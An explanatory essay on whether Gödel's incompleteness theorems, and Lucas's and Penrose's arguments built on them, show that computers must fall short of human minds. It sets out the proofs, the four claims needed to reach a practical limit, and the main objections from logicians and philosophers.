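# Do Gödel's theorems or Penrose's arguments limit what computers can do in practice?

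## What the claim says and what Gödel proved

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems showing, roughly, that no consistent set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic can settle every question of arithmetic or prove its own consistency. The theorems apply to computers because computers work by fixed rules. Since the 1950s a number of writers have claimed that people are not limited in this way. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's work shows that the mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and added that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

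People sometimes make the further claim that silicon machines will for this reason fall short of people in practice. Much of the concern about artificial intelligence rests on the expectation that machines will match or exceed people at research, planning, persuasion or breaking into computer systems. If mathematics had already shown that computers must remain below the level of human thought, part of that concern would be misplaced, and we would know this without waiting for experiments. If no such limit follows, the reassurance is false. Popular versions of Gödel's theorems tend to be stronger than the theorems themselves, and much of the disagreement comes from that difference.

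### Formal systems and the programs that list their theorems

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules of inference for deriving further statements. As Panu Raatikainen explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there must be an algorithm for deciding whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A person or a program can therefore check a supposed proof line by line without understanding what it is about. A system "proves" a statement if the statement can be derived from its axioms by its rules. Two systems that come up constantly in this subject are Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for all ordinary mathematics.

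A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is consistent if it never proves both. An inconsistent system is worthless because any statement can be derived from a contradiction. A sound system proves only true statements, which is a stronger property than consistency. In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) gives the example of someone who believes that a giant purple boogeyman lives on the moon. The belief is false, but it may be consistent with everything else the person believes about boogeymen.

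The corresponding notion for computers is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in the current square, writes a new one, moves one square backwards or forwards, and either changes state or halts (Aaronson, *PHYS771 Lecture 3*). Turing showed that a single "universal" machine can simulate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. Nearly all logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure one would intuitively call mechanical. A laptop can compute only things that a Turing machine can, and not all of them, because its memory is finite.

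Gödel's theorems bear on computers only because formal systems and programs are two descriptions of the same thing. Any formal system can be turned into a program that goes through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each is a valid proof, and prints the last line of those that are. The program eventually prints every provable statement. In the other direction, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, points to a lemma by William Craig. For any program that outputs statements, the lemma supplies axioms and rules that yield the same statements, or at least those statements together with their logical consequences. Chalmers warns that the resulting system may be extraordinarily complex, with "rules" about as complicated as the original program. A neural network that answers mathematical questions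 has a corresponding formal system in this sense, even though nobody who looked inside the network would find anything resembling an axiom. Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, treats the correspondence as uncontroversial, a basic theorem of computability theory.

Such a program will eventually print any provable statement, but if a statement is not provable, the program keeps running and someone watching never learns from it that the statement won't appear. For some sets, a program can list all the members, but no program can decide for every item whether it belongs. Raatikainen regards the existence of such sets as, at the most abstract level, the essence of Gödel's first theorem.

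### The two theorems

In its modern form the first incompleteness theorem runs as follows.

Gödel's **first theorem** is that if a consistent formal system F contains a certain small amount of arithmetic, then some statement in the language of F can be neither proved nor refuted in F.

The small amount of arithmetic needed is Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. A system with a different vocabulary, such as set theory, also qualifies if one can translate those seven axioms into it. A statement is independent of F if F neither proves nor refutes it.

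Gödel's original proof had to assume slightly more than consistency. His method produces a statement G(F), called the Gödel sentence, which F proves is equivalent to "F does not prove G(F)". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F). To show that F cannot refute G(F) either, Gödel assumed ω-consistency, which means that F never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that this number lacks it. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, which amounts to "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter disproof". The theorem above includes Rosser's improvement.

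**Second theorem.** Let F be a consistent formal system that contains a little more arithmetic than the first theorem needs. Then F does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical statement that expresses F's consistency.

The standard proofs of the second theorem require F to contain something like primitive recursive arithmetic, which adds a restricted form of mathematical induction to Robinson arithmetic. They also require Con(F) to express consistency in a natural way, because F can prove the "consistency" statement based on Rosser's contrived definition of provability.

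These conditions exclude some useful systems. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it. In 1948 Alfred Tarski showed that the same holds for the elementary theory of the real numbers and for elementary Euclidean geometry. But if F does meet the conditions, adding a true statement that F cannot prove as a new axiom does not make it complete, because the result is another formal system to which the theorem also applies.

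### A proof by way of the halting problem

Gödel's proof assigns a number to every formula and derivation, so that statements about proofs become statements about arithmetic. Readers used to computers can follow a shorter proof that uses a theorem of Turing's.

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem asks for a program that can always tell which. In the notation of a computer science course, CS 70 (2019), it would be a program TestHalt(P, x) that answers "yes" if program P halts on input x and "no" if P runs for ever. (Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers*, works with machines that print digits endlessly and machines that stop doing so, but the idea is the same.) Suppose that someone had written TestHalt. One could then write this:

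```
Contrary(P):
    if TestHalt(P, P) answers "yes", loop for ever
    otherwise, halt
```

A program is text, so we can give Contrary its own text as input. If TestHalt outputs that Contrary halts on that input, Contrary loops forever. If TestHalt outputs that Contrary does not halt, Contrary halts at once. TestHalt is wrong either way, and the same argument applies to any program written to do its job. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single program solves every instance of it correctly. Many instances are still easy. For example, a one-line program that prints "hello" clearly halts.

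Aaronson teaches a short proof of incompleteness that uses the halting problem. Suppose a formal system F is sound and complete and can express statements about Turing machines. Then a computer could decide whether any program M halts by listing F's proofs until it finds one that M halts or one that M runs for ever. One of the two must appear because F is complete, and its conclusion must be true because F is sound. But no computer can decide the halting problem, so no such F exists.

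That argument shows that F has a gap but doesn't identify it. A small variation on a proof in *Turing Machines and Godel's Theorems* (2003) does. Let D be a program that takes the text of a program P, searches through all the proofs of F for a proof that P never halts when run on its own text, and halts if it finds one. Suppose that D is run on its own text and that F proves this run never halts. D will find the proof and halt. But a run that halts has finitely many steps, which F can verify one at a time, so F also proves that the run halts. F is therefore inconsistent. If F is consistent, no such proof exists and D searches forever, so "D never halts when run on its own text" is a true statement that F does not prove, and it serves as the Gödel sentence.

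The second theorem, that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, follows from the reasoning in the last paragraph. That reasoning is elementary enough to write out as a proof within F, though the details are laborious. F therefore proves "if F is consistent, D never halts on its own text". If F also proved that it was consistent, it would prove that D never halts on its own text, which a consistent F cannot do.

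The simplest form of the halting argument rules out systems that are both sound and complete. Rosser's theorem is stronger because it rules out all systems that are both consistent and complete, and a consistent system can be unsound. For example, if F is consistent, the second theorem implies that adding the false axiom "F is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. Aaronson covers such cases by replacing the halting problem with a different one. The new problem requires a program that always halts, accepts when a given machine M accepts, and rejects when M rejects. If M runs for ever, the program may do either. A solution could be used to build a program that always halts and reverses the verdict of any machine run on its own description. Given its own description, this program would have to accept if it rejects and reject if it accepts, so no solution can exist. But a complete and consistent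 system would provide one, by searching for a proof or a disproof of "M accepts" and going by whichever comes first. Completeness ensures that the search ends, and consistency ensures that the answer is right whenever M halts.

### What does not follow

People often describe the Gödel sentence as "true but unprovable", and the phrase invites two mistakes.

Provability is always relative to a particular system, so Gödel did not find truths that lie beyond all proof. Any statement that F fails to prove can be proved in another system, if only one that adopts the statement as an axiom. There are less trivial examples. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic from a stronger principle of induction. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers, which can grow enormously, always reach zero in the end. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982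 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which mathematicians had accepted for decades on the strength of methods that go beyond Peano arithmetic. A program can list the theorems of those stronger systems as easily as it can list those of Peano arithmetic. The case of ZFC is more serious, because an arithmetical truth that ZFC does not prove is out of reach of the methods that mathematicians now regard as ordinary. Raatikainen grants that to prove it they would need principles that they do not currently consider beyond question.

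The other mistake is to drop the condition that F is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if F in the argument above were inconsistent, it would prove that D never halts. D would find that proof and halt, which would make the statement false. To assert the Gödel sentence of F outright, you therefore have to know that F is consistent. Anyone can derive the conditional statement that the sentence is true if F is consistent, and so can a program that lists the theorems of F.

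The logician Yong Cheng makes this precise in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019). There is a program which, given the description of any machine whose output is a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic, returns a true statement of arithmetic that the theory does not prove. A computer can therefore find a truth that such a machine misses, but no program can tell in every case whether a machine's output is consistent. A common misreading drops the consistency condition and concludes that the program, or a human in its place, can outdo every machine.

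The second theorem concerns derivations of Con(F) within F, so it does not make consistency unknowable. For many systems, mathematicians have convincing consistency proofs that use resources outside the system, as Gentzen's proof for Peano arithmetic does.

Logicians call a single statement "undecidable" when a given system can neither prove nor disprove it, but they also use the word for a class of questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. "Independent" is a less ambiguous word for the single statement. The halting problem is undecidable in the second sense. An individual yes-or-no question can't be, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly.

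### From the theorem to a practical limit

To get from Gödel to a limit on what computers can do in practice, one needs four claims.

1. Every sound machine misses some truths: if a program prints only true statements of arithmetic, there are other true ones that it never prints.
2. Human mathematicians can see those truths, so they are not machines.
3. The brain uses physics that silicon cannot reproduce.
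4. The difference shows in tasks that matter.

The halting argument proves claim 1. The claim covers only sound machines, meaning those that never print falsehoods, and it would not cover a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Claim 1 alone does not show that machines are more limited than people, because if human mathematical reasoning is sound and some program could reproduce it, there are truths that people will never reach either.

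Philosophers, logicians and physicists dispute the other three. Lucas and Penrose defend claim 2, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Raatikainen reports a wide consensus that the arguments for it fail. Any discussion of the claim has to idealise the human mind. Koellner takes the opposing thesis, mechanism, to be that some Turing machine could produce exactly the mathematical results that a human mind could if it were free of the limitations and defects of actual minds. He leaves aside creativity, moral judgement and falling in love. A proof that mechanism in this sense is false would therefore apply only to the mathematical results of an imaginary mathematician with unlimited time.

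If claim 2 were true and thinking is done by the physical brain, then no computer could fully simulate the brain's physics. This is how Penrose arrives at claim 3. The mechanism he proposes for it is objective reduction, in which gravity causes quantum states to collapse with an outcome that no computer could calculate. Claim 3 could be true even if claim 2 were false, but support for it would then have to come from experiments, not from Gödel's theorems.

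Claim 4 is easy to overlook. The statements that Gödel's construction produces are, when written out in full, enormously complicated formulas of interest only as examples of incompleteness. A mind might outperform every computer on such statements and still have no advantage in designing a drug or finding a software flaw. Anyone who takes comfort from Gödel about what machines will do has to show that the advantage carries over to practical tasks, and claims 1 to 3 give no reason to think it does.

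### Behaviour and consciousness

Penrose writes about consciousness as much as ability, and the two need separate treatment. In *Shadows of the Mind* he distinguishes four positions, which Chalmers restates. Position A is that all thinking is computation, and that carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness. B is that a computer can simulate everything the brain physically does, but the simulation alone does not produce awareness. C, which Penrose holds, is that awareness arises from physical action in the brain that no computer can properly simulate. D is that awareness has no scientific explanation, physical or computational.

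Chalmers objects that the list mixes three questions: what it takes to simulate the brain's physical action, what it takes to bring about awareness, and what it takes to explain awareness. Here are the positions sorted by question. A dash marks a question that a position doesn't cover.

| Position | To simulate the brain's action | To bring about awareness | To explain awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
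| A | Computation is enough | Computation is enough | – |
| B | Computation is enough | Physics beyond computation | – |
| C | Physics beyond computation | Physics beyond computation | – |
| D | – | – | Not even physics is enough |

D is compatible with each of the others. Chalmers combines it with A. He thinks the right computation would produce both human behaviour and consciousness, but that neither computation nor physics would explain why the consciousness exists.

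Only the first column bears on what machines can do. A and B have the same implications for machine performance. The philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese room argument is the best-known case for something like B, can accept that a program might one day prove theorems and run a company as well as any person while experiencing nothing. Of the four positions, only C implies that some of the brain's physical action cannot be simulated by a computer, and this would make computers fail at a task people care about only if claim 4 is also true.

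Chalmers also thinks Penrose's proposal in physics is better suited to explaining behaviour than awareness. If human behaviour turned out to be uncomputable, a process in quantum gravity might conceivably help to explain how. But why such a process should give rise to experience is as puzzling as why a computation should. Most of *Shadows of the Mind* deals with the question of simulation, and Penrose's main evidence there is the ability he believes mathematicians have to recognise as true the statements that a given formal system cannot prove.

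## Lucas's argument and Penrose's first argument

### Turing's answer and Gödel's disjunction

Alan Turing had answered the argument from Gödel's theorem against thinking machines more than ten years before Lucas published his version. On 20 February 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). Turing (1950) called this argument the mathematical objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, summarises Turing's answer as being that every machine gets some questions wrong but so does every person, and that someone who catches one machine out has not beaten all machines at once.

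The 1947 remark depends on a condition in the theorem. Claim 1, that every sound machine misses some truths, covers only machines that never print a falsehood. No infallible program can solve the halting problem, but a program that can revise its answers will eventually be right about whether any given program halts. It first answers "runs for ever", then simulates the other program and switches to "halts" if the simulation ends. It revises each answer at most once, but it can never mark a "runs for ever" as final.

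The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes Gödel's own conclusion, from a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about the whole-number solutions of equations. To see why, suppose that some machine produces exactly the arithmetic that people could ever prove, all of it true. By the first theorem, there is a true statement that the machine never produces. By supposition, people cannot prove it either, and they cannot refute it because it is true. No human proof will ever settle it. Anyone who denies that such problems exist must therefore deny that the mind's mathematics is that of a machine.

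Gödel claimed no more than this because his theorem does not show which of the two alternatives is true. To establish the first, he would have needed a proof that people can in principle settle every problem of this kind, and he had none. He also could not exclude the possibility that Penrose (1996), in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, describes as Gödel's "theorem-proving machine". This would be a sound program that matches human mathematical understanding, which people might come across by experiment but whose soundness they could not perceive. Lucas later argued that Gödel privately thought the second alternative false. That may be so, but Gödel did not present this conviction as a theorem. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, cites the logician George Boolos, who found it far from obvious what it means to call the mind a Turing machine, since one would still have to say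 how the machine is supposed to represent the mind.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas thought that he could establish the first alternative outright. His argument goes like this:

1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and a finite number of built-in assumptions. With enough time and paper, anyone could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference.
2. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system.
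3. If the system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A rational person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind. The same goes for any other machine.

Lucas argues that adding a randomising device makes no difference, because a machine meant to do arithmetic may choose randomly only between legitimate steps.

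Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas looks for something it cannot do. If the mechanist then adds the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas answers Turing in the same way. A victory over one machine is enough each time, because the mechanist needs a single machine that can do everything a mind can. The victory can also be trivial, because Lucas is arguing only that minds and machines are different, not that minds are better. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect that he had read to a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) separates the proof directed at a particular machine from what he calls a "hand-waving" case for thinking that a proof of the same sort will always be available against the next one.

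Lucas expects that engineers will be able to build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect. He thinks engineers cannot build one machine that simulates every piece, but he admits that the question a given machine fails on is "niggling, even trivial". He also uses the word "machine" narrowly, so that anything able to answer its own Gödel question is by definition not a machine. Turing had suggested that machines above a certain level of complexity might begin to have ideas of their own, as a nuclear pile changes its behaviour above a critical size. Lucas allows that this could happen, but he would then say that the engineers had created a mind. So even if every step of his argument were right, it would not follow that something built out of silicon must do worse than people at some task.

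### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The best-known objection to step 4 comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Lucas runs together two statements about a formal system F:

- I can see that, if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true.
- If F is consistent, I can see that its Gödel sentence is true.

Gödel's reasoning lets people conclude only that if a formal system F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. A program that lists the theorems of F can also produce this conditional statement. Lucas's argument needs people to know that the Gödel sentence is true, which requires knowing that F is consistent.

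Lucas replies that the mechanist has to supply this knowledge, because anyone who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be able to say whether it would ever prove its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and will assert anything, which makes it a poor model. If it would not, it is consistent, because there is a sentence it cannot prove. A person who learns this can conclude that the Gödel sentence is true.

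But the mechanist could be right about the machine and still have no answer. Knowing that a program will never print its Gödel sentence amounts to knowing that the corresponding system is consistent, and as the logician Hao Wang objected, there is no general procedure for finding that out. Lucas answers that people can sometimes tell, as Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic. But Gentzen used principles from outside Peano arithmetic. A machine that matched all of human mathematics would already have every principle that people could use to prove its system consistent, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that people can go beyond their own principles in the way they go beyond those of Peano arithmetic.

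Taking the mechanist's word raises another difficulty. If a person may learn from somebody else that F is consistent, a programmer may also add that statement to the machine as an axiom, and the machine will then print F's Gödel sentence. Lucas would object that it has become a different machine, but the person has also acquired a new premise. Chalmers argues, in his discussion of Penrose, that no contradiction arises if a system learns from external sources that it is consistent, but only if it reaches that conclusion entirely by its own resources.

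Putnam also suggested to Lucas, in conversation, that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so Lucas could not find one that such a machine cannot prove. Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both sides of a contradiction and every other sentence too. He considers a machine with a rule to prevent this, such as rejecting the longer of two proofs when their conclusions contradict each other. He dismisses this as special pleading, since the machine would accept a form of argument in one case and reject it in another only because the conclusion is unwelcome.

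The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, thinks that this misunderstands computers. He imagines a program that replies "false" to the statement that the earth is flat, "true" to the statement that it is not, and "P and not-P" to any other statement P. The rules that take the computer from one state to the next are consistent, since they never require it to be in two states at once. The sentences it prints can still contradict each other, but contradictions on one subject do not force it to print nonsense on every other. A single contradiction makes every statement provable only in a formal system, where every logical consequence counts as a theorem.

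In his retrospect, Lucas considers a harder case, in which the mind is a machine with an inconsistency too deep to come to light in a lifetime. He admits that his argument "can avail us nothing" here, but he rejects the possibility because, he argues, it would make all argument irrational, including the mechanist's. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. The informal set theory that mathematicians once used turned out to be inconsistent, as Lucas points out, and they repaired it without having to discard what they had learned about numbers.

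### Being a machine without knowing which

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that even if people are consistent, they might be unable to do what Lucas requires, because constructing a system's Gödel sentence takes a thorough understanding of how the system works. Logicians understand textbook systems that well, but the system that corresponds to a human mind would probably be far too complicated. On this view, Lucas has established at most that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetic, or people cannot comprehend the one that does. Gödel had already reached a similar conclusion.

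Lucas replies first that a person who is stuck could get help from other mathematicians and from computers. This reply is weak if no group of people could understand the system. His second reply is to a mechanist who offers a "black box" and declines to say what is inside. Lucas thinks the claim that such a box is a machine is empty, since for all anyone knows it contains a little man. This reply would exclude machines that Turing explicitly meant to include. In Turing's paper, a team of engineers may use largely experimental methods to build a machine that works, and be unable to describe satisfactorily how it operates. The claim that it is a machine is not empty, because people may be able to inspect every instruction in its program. But they may still not understand the program well enough to judge whether everything it prints will be true.

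David Lewis raised a related objection in 1969. He used the name "Lucas arithmetic" for a body of truths that no machine can produce in full. If Lucas could produce all of it, he would not be a machine, but Lewis saw no reason to think that Lucas could in general tell what belongs to it. Lucas answered that he needs only the one sentence that the machine under discussion cannot prove. But that sentence depends on which machine the mechanist proposes, so to be confident of winning against all of them, Lucas has to be confident that he could verify whichever sentence came up, which is the general ability that Lewis questioned.

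In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, C. Whiteley doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the issue, but he did not defend mechanism. His counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else is free to say so. Nobody would infer that Lucas's mind is inferior to everyone else's, or of a different kind. The example shows that a speaker can be unable to assert a truth consistently merely because it is about that speaker. The comparison may not be exact, because Whiteley's sentence is in ordinary English and has some of the slipperiness of "this sentence is false", while a Gödel sentence is a definite statement about numbers. Penrose makes this objection to similar sentences that critics wrote using his name.

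David Boyer objected in 1983 that everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite, so a program could reproduce it. Lucas replies that this is true only after the person is dead, and that the question is whether a machine could copy a living person, who could still do many different things. The reply is fair, since nobody can list in advance everything a person will say and do. It also means that Lucas's argument concerns what a mind could do without limit, and no finite record of performance could confirm that a mind has the ability he claims for it.

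### Penrose's first argument

In *The Emperor's New Mind* Penrose argued much as Lucas had, but used Turing's halting problem in place of Gödel's sentence. *Shadows of the Mind* states the argument more carefully. This version concerns the methods that mathematicians share, so it does not depend on whether a particular person can find his or her "own" algorithm. It also limits the conclusion to procedures that people can know to be sound.

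Let A be a procedure that takes a program and an input and halts only if it has established that the program never halts on that input. Suppose that A is sound and contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a program never halts on a given input.

The next step repeats the earlier proof with the program D, but uses A in place of the search through the proofs of F. D applies A to a program and that program's own text, and halts if A halts. When D runs on its own text, it never halts, and A never establishes that fact. Anyone who knows that A is sound can establish it by this argument. So A cannot contain all the methods of people who know that it is sound. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm to find out what is true.

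In his 1996 reply to nine commentators in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose remarks that none of them disputed this conclusion. Chalmers says it seems correct, and McDermott calls it "correct but harmless". The conclusion still allows that human mathematics could be computation, because the algorithm could be unsound, or it could be sound without anyone being able to know that it is. The disagreement is about whether Penrose rules out these two possibilities.

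Penrose argues against the possibility that mathematicians use an algorithm that is sound but cannot be known to be sound. Such an algorithm, he says, would consist of axioms and rules. Mathematicians would be able to see that each axiom is true, and they would hardly rely on a rule they found fundamentally dubious, so they would know that the whole system was sound. Chalmers regards this as one of the least convincing parts of the book. If the program simulates a brain, the "rules" that Craig's lemma supplies may be about as complicated as the brain process itself. People would then be unable to judge whether the rules are valid, but that would not make the rules dubious. People also could not discover by introspection which system they are. Putnam found a similar gap in Penrose's list of cases, which covers programs simple enough to grasp fully and programs too long for anyone to write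 down. It omits programs that are short enough to write down but too long for anyone to understand well enough to vouch for them.

Penrose replies that he finds such an algorithm far-fetched, but never claimed it was logically impossible. He argues that it would have to cope with mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and that natural selection would not have favoured that ability in our remote ancestors. They could have benefited from a general quality of understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. If people set out to build the algorithm instead, they would know the procedures they used, including any learning process, and he argues that one could then construct the corresponding formal system.

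These arguments are about plausibility and depend little on Gödel's theorem. The point about evolution applies to an algorithm specialised for advanced logic. But if natural selection could favour general understanding regardless of its later use in set theory, it could also have favoured a general ability to learn that happened to be computational. As for artificial systems, someone can know how a program was built without knowing that everything it prints will be true.

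Feferman, a logician, corrects several technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel, but says that they do not by themselves undermine the case. He disagrees with Penrose about how people come to trust a formal system. Penrose tends to assume that they do so by understanding what the axioms are about and seeing that they are true. Feferman points out that there are other ways. Logicians have shown that many strong systems are consistent if certain weaker or more constructive systems are, so one can accept the Gödel sentence of a strong system without believing in the infinite sets that the system seems to describe. He also mentions a result that bears on claim 4, that the difference shows in tasks that matter. Logicians can formalise most everyday mathematics in relatively weak systems, and apparently all the mathematics that science uses in a system whose consistency reduces to that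 of Peano arithmetic. If he is right, an ability to see truths beyond set theory would give a mind little advantage in physics or engineering.

### Slips and unassailable beliefs

McDermott prefers the other answer, that mathematicians are not sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that it contained an error. McDermott argues that for those eleven years the mathematical community accepted something that contradicted its other commitments, and that there is no reason to suppose any other period is free of such errors. Gödel's theorem would not apply to an algorithm that was as good as human mathematicians and as fallible.

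Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes but does not think this matters. He distinguishes slips, which mathematicians can correct by their own standards, from beliefs they hold to be unassailably true. In *Shadows of the Mind* he imagines a robot mathematician that attaches a star to the statements it is completely certain of (hence the star in McDermott's title). His argument is only about the starred statements, so it allows any number of errors in the robot's other output.

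McDermott asks what in human practice corresponds to the star. Publication in a good journal is not enough, since Kempe's proof was published. Surviving for a hundred years after publication is not enough either, since some errors have lasted longer. Provability in a particular formal system is ruled out because Penrose argues that no such system captures what mathematicians know. That seems to leave a feeling of certainty, but mathematicians have felt certain of things that were false. McDermott does not see how unassailability could be both informal and guaranteed accurate, as Penrose wants.

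In 1996 Penrose answered that computation cannot provide this combination. He argued that if mathematicians can guarantee that a set of rules is sound, they can also guarantee that its Gödel sentence is true. Since that sentence cannot be proved from the rules, no set of rules captures everything mathematicians can guarantee. He added that errors count as errors only against an ideal standard of proof, and that mathematicians, given enough time, can normally tell whether an argument meets it. He asked how they could have access to this non-computational standard if they were merely computational. Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem also supplied an important ingredient of the successful proof in 1976. Penrose argued, finally, that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all the science that depends on it would collapse.

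Mathematicians correct one another, and their accepted results are remarkably reliable, but a program can correct itself too. The halting predictor described earlier approaches a standard that no infallible program could meet by making mistakes and withdrawing them. However, it has no star that it can safely attach to every true answer. Penrose's argument requires that people have such a star, or something near it, whereas the history of mathematics suggests that their confidence is high but imperfect. The warning about science also seems exaggerated, because an error at the outer edge of what mathematicians find convincing would not bring down a bridge, just as Kempe's error did not.

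Chalmers declines to take McDermott's route. If human unsoundness were the only thing wrong with Penrose's argument, he says, it would follow that no sound system could duplicate certain parts of our arithmetical competence, and that our errors were somehow essential to our seeing that Gödel sentences are true. He finds this implausible. He is willing to grant that people have a sound underlying competence, and denies only that they could recognise the system that embodies it. (Penrose has a second argument, designed to work without this recognition.)

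### Adding consistency statements for ever

Lucas argues that the mind can always go a step further than any machine. An example shows how much of this a machine can do by itself.

Let P<sub>0</sub> be Peano arithmetic. Let P<sub>1</sub> be P<sub>0</sub> with an added axiom stating that P<sub>0</sub> is consistent, let P<sub>2</sub> be P<sub>1</sub> with an added axiom stating that P<sub>1</sub> is consistent, and so on. Each system after P<sub>0</sub> proves the Gödel sentence of the one before it. Writing the new axioms takes no insight, because they all have the same form. A short program can generate them and list the theorems of every system in the series.

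Lucas calls this program a machine with a "Gödelizing operator" and points out that it is still a single machine. Its axioms together form one formal system, P<sub>ω</sub>, where ω (omega) is the first position after all the whole numbers. P<sub>ω</sub> does not prove its own consistency. A person who trusts it can add the statement that it is consistent and get P<sub>ω+1</sub>. But a better program can do the same, go on to P<sub>ω+2</sub>, P<sub>ω+3</sub> and the rest, and then collect all of these into a system at position ω+ω.

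Positions like these are called ordinals, and they continue well beyond ω+ω. To build the system at an infinite ordinal, a program needs a name for that ordinal, which is in effect a rule that generates the positions below it. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no program can produce names for all the ordinals that have names. From time to time somebody has to think of a new kind of name that includes all the old ones.

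According to Feferman, Turing found in 1939 that the systems built with such names, starting from Peano arithmetic, together prove every true statement of the form "this computation never halts", and do so at surprisingly low ordinals. This does not provide an escape from Gödel's theorem, because of how the names are chosen. Given a statement, Turing constructs a name that stands for an ordinal only if the statement is true. To trust the resulting proof, one must already know that the name stands for an ordinal, which is as hard as knowing whether the statement is true. Turing held that recognising a formula as the name of an ordinal takes intuition and is not a mechanical step.

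Turing had hoped to go further and cover statements such as "this program halts on every input". Feferman proved in 1962 that adding consistency statements is not enough for these, but that adding a stronger kind of axiom is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. Such an axiom states, roughly, that if a system proves each particular case of a general statement about numbers, then the general statement is true. Again, one has to follow the right names for the ordinals. Penrose acknowledges, and Feferman agrees, that no procedure laid down in advance can do this for all the ordinals.

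Douglas Hofstadter argued that the mind would also run out of new names for ordinals eventually. Lucas answers that this assumes what Hofstadter has to prove, and that in any case only the mechanist needs names for the difficult ordinals. He says the mind only has to take the next step from whatever machine the mechanist has produced, and that this step is always easy.

Lucas's next step, adding the statement that the system is consistent, is easy to write down but not always safe to take. Feferman gives an example that starts from Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This enlarged system is consistent. But adding the statement that it is consistent makes it inconsistent, because the statement implies that Peano arithmetic, which the system contains, is consistent too, and this contradicts the false axiom. So a person must know more than that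 the machine is consistent before taking the step. When the machine is based on an unfamiliar name for a very large ordinal, the person must know that the name is genuine, and faces the same difficulty as the machine in finding out. Chalmers thinks that Penrose's argument has force only in this region. People can see that the methods of everyday mathematics are sound, but near the limit of their ability to keep adding such statements, there could well be a rule that they use correctly and cannot see to be valid.

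I. J. Good and Judson Webb pose a dilemma for Lucas. If he can prove that he will always be able to take the next step, someone can turn the proof into a program that takes it. If he can't prove it, he hasn't shown that he differs from a machine. Lucas accepts that he has no proof that would satisfy a determined mechanist. He says that a reasonable person can "get the hang" of the procedure and be justifiably confident of going on, as people often are with skills they can't spell out. According to Lucas, Gödel also rejected mechanism, because of our ability to keep thinking of new definitions for ordinals and stronger axioms for sets. Perhaps people do have an unlimited ability of this kind, but neither Lucas nor Penrose has derived it from the incompleteness theorems. The finite list of ordinals that mathematicians have named isn't evidence for it either, because a machine could have produced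 the same list.

### What logicians think

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raatikainen reports a wide consensus that these arguments fail, but critics disagree about where they fail. Lucas takes some comfort from this, observing that each critic objects to a different point and accepts the points that others reject. The argument, though, requires people to be sound, to know that they are sound, and to be able to recognise the system that would describe them. It fails if any one of these requirements is not met, so McDermott and Chalmers can disagree about which one it is without supporting Lucas.

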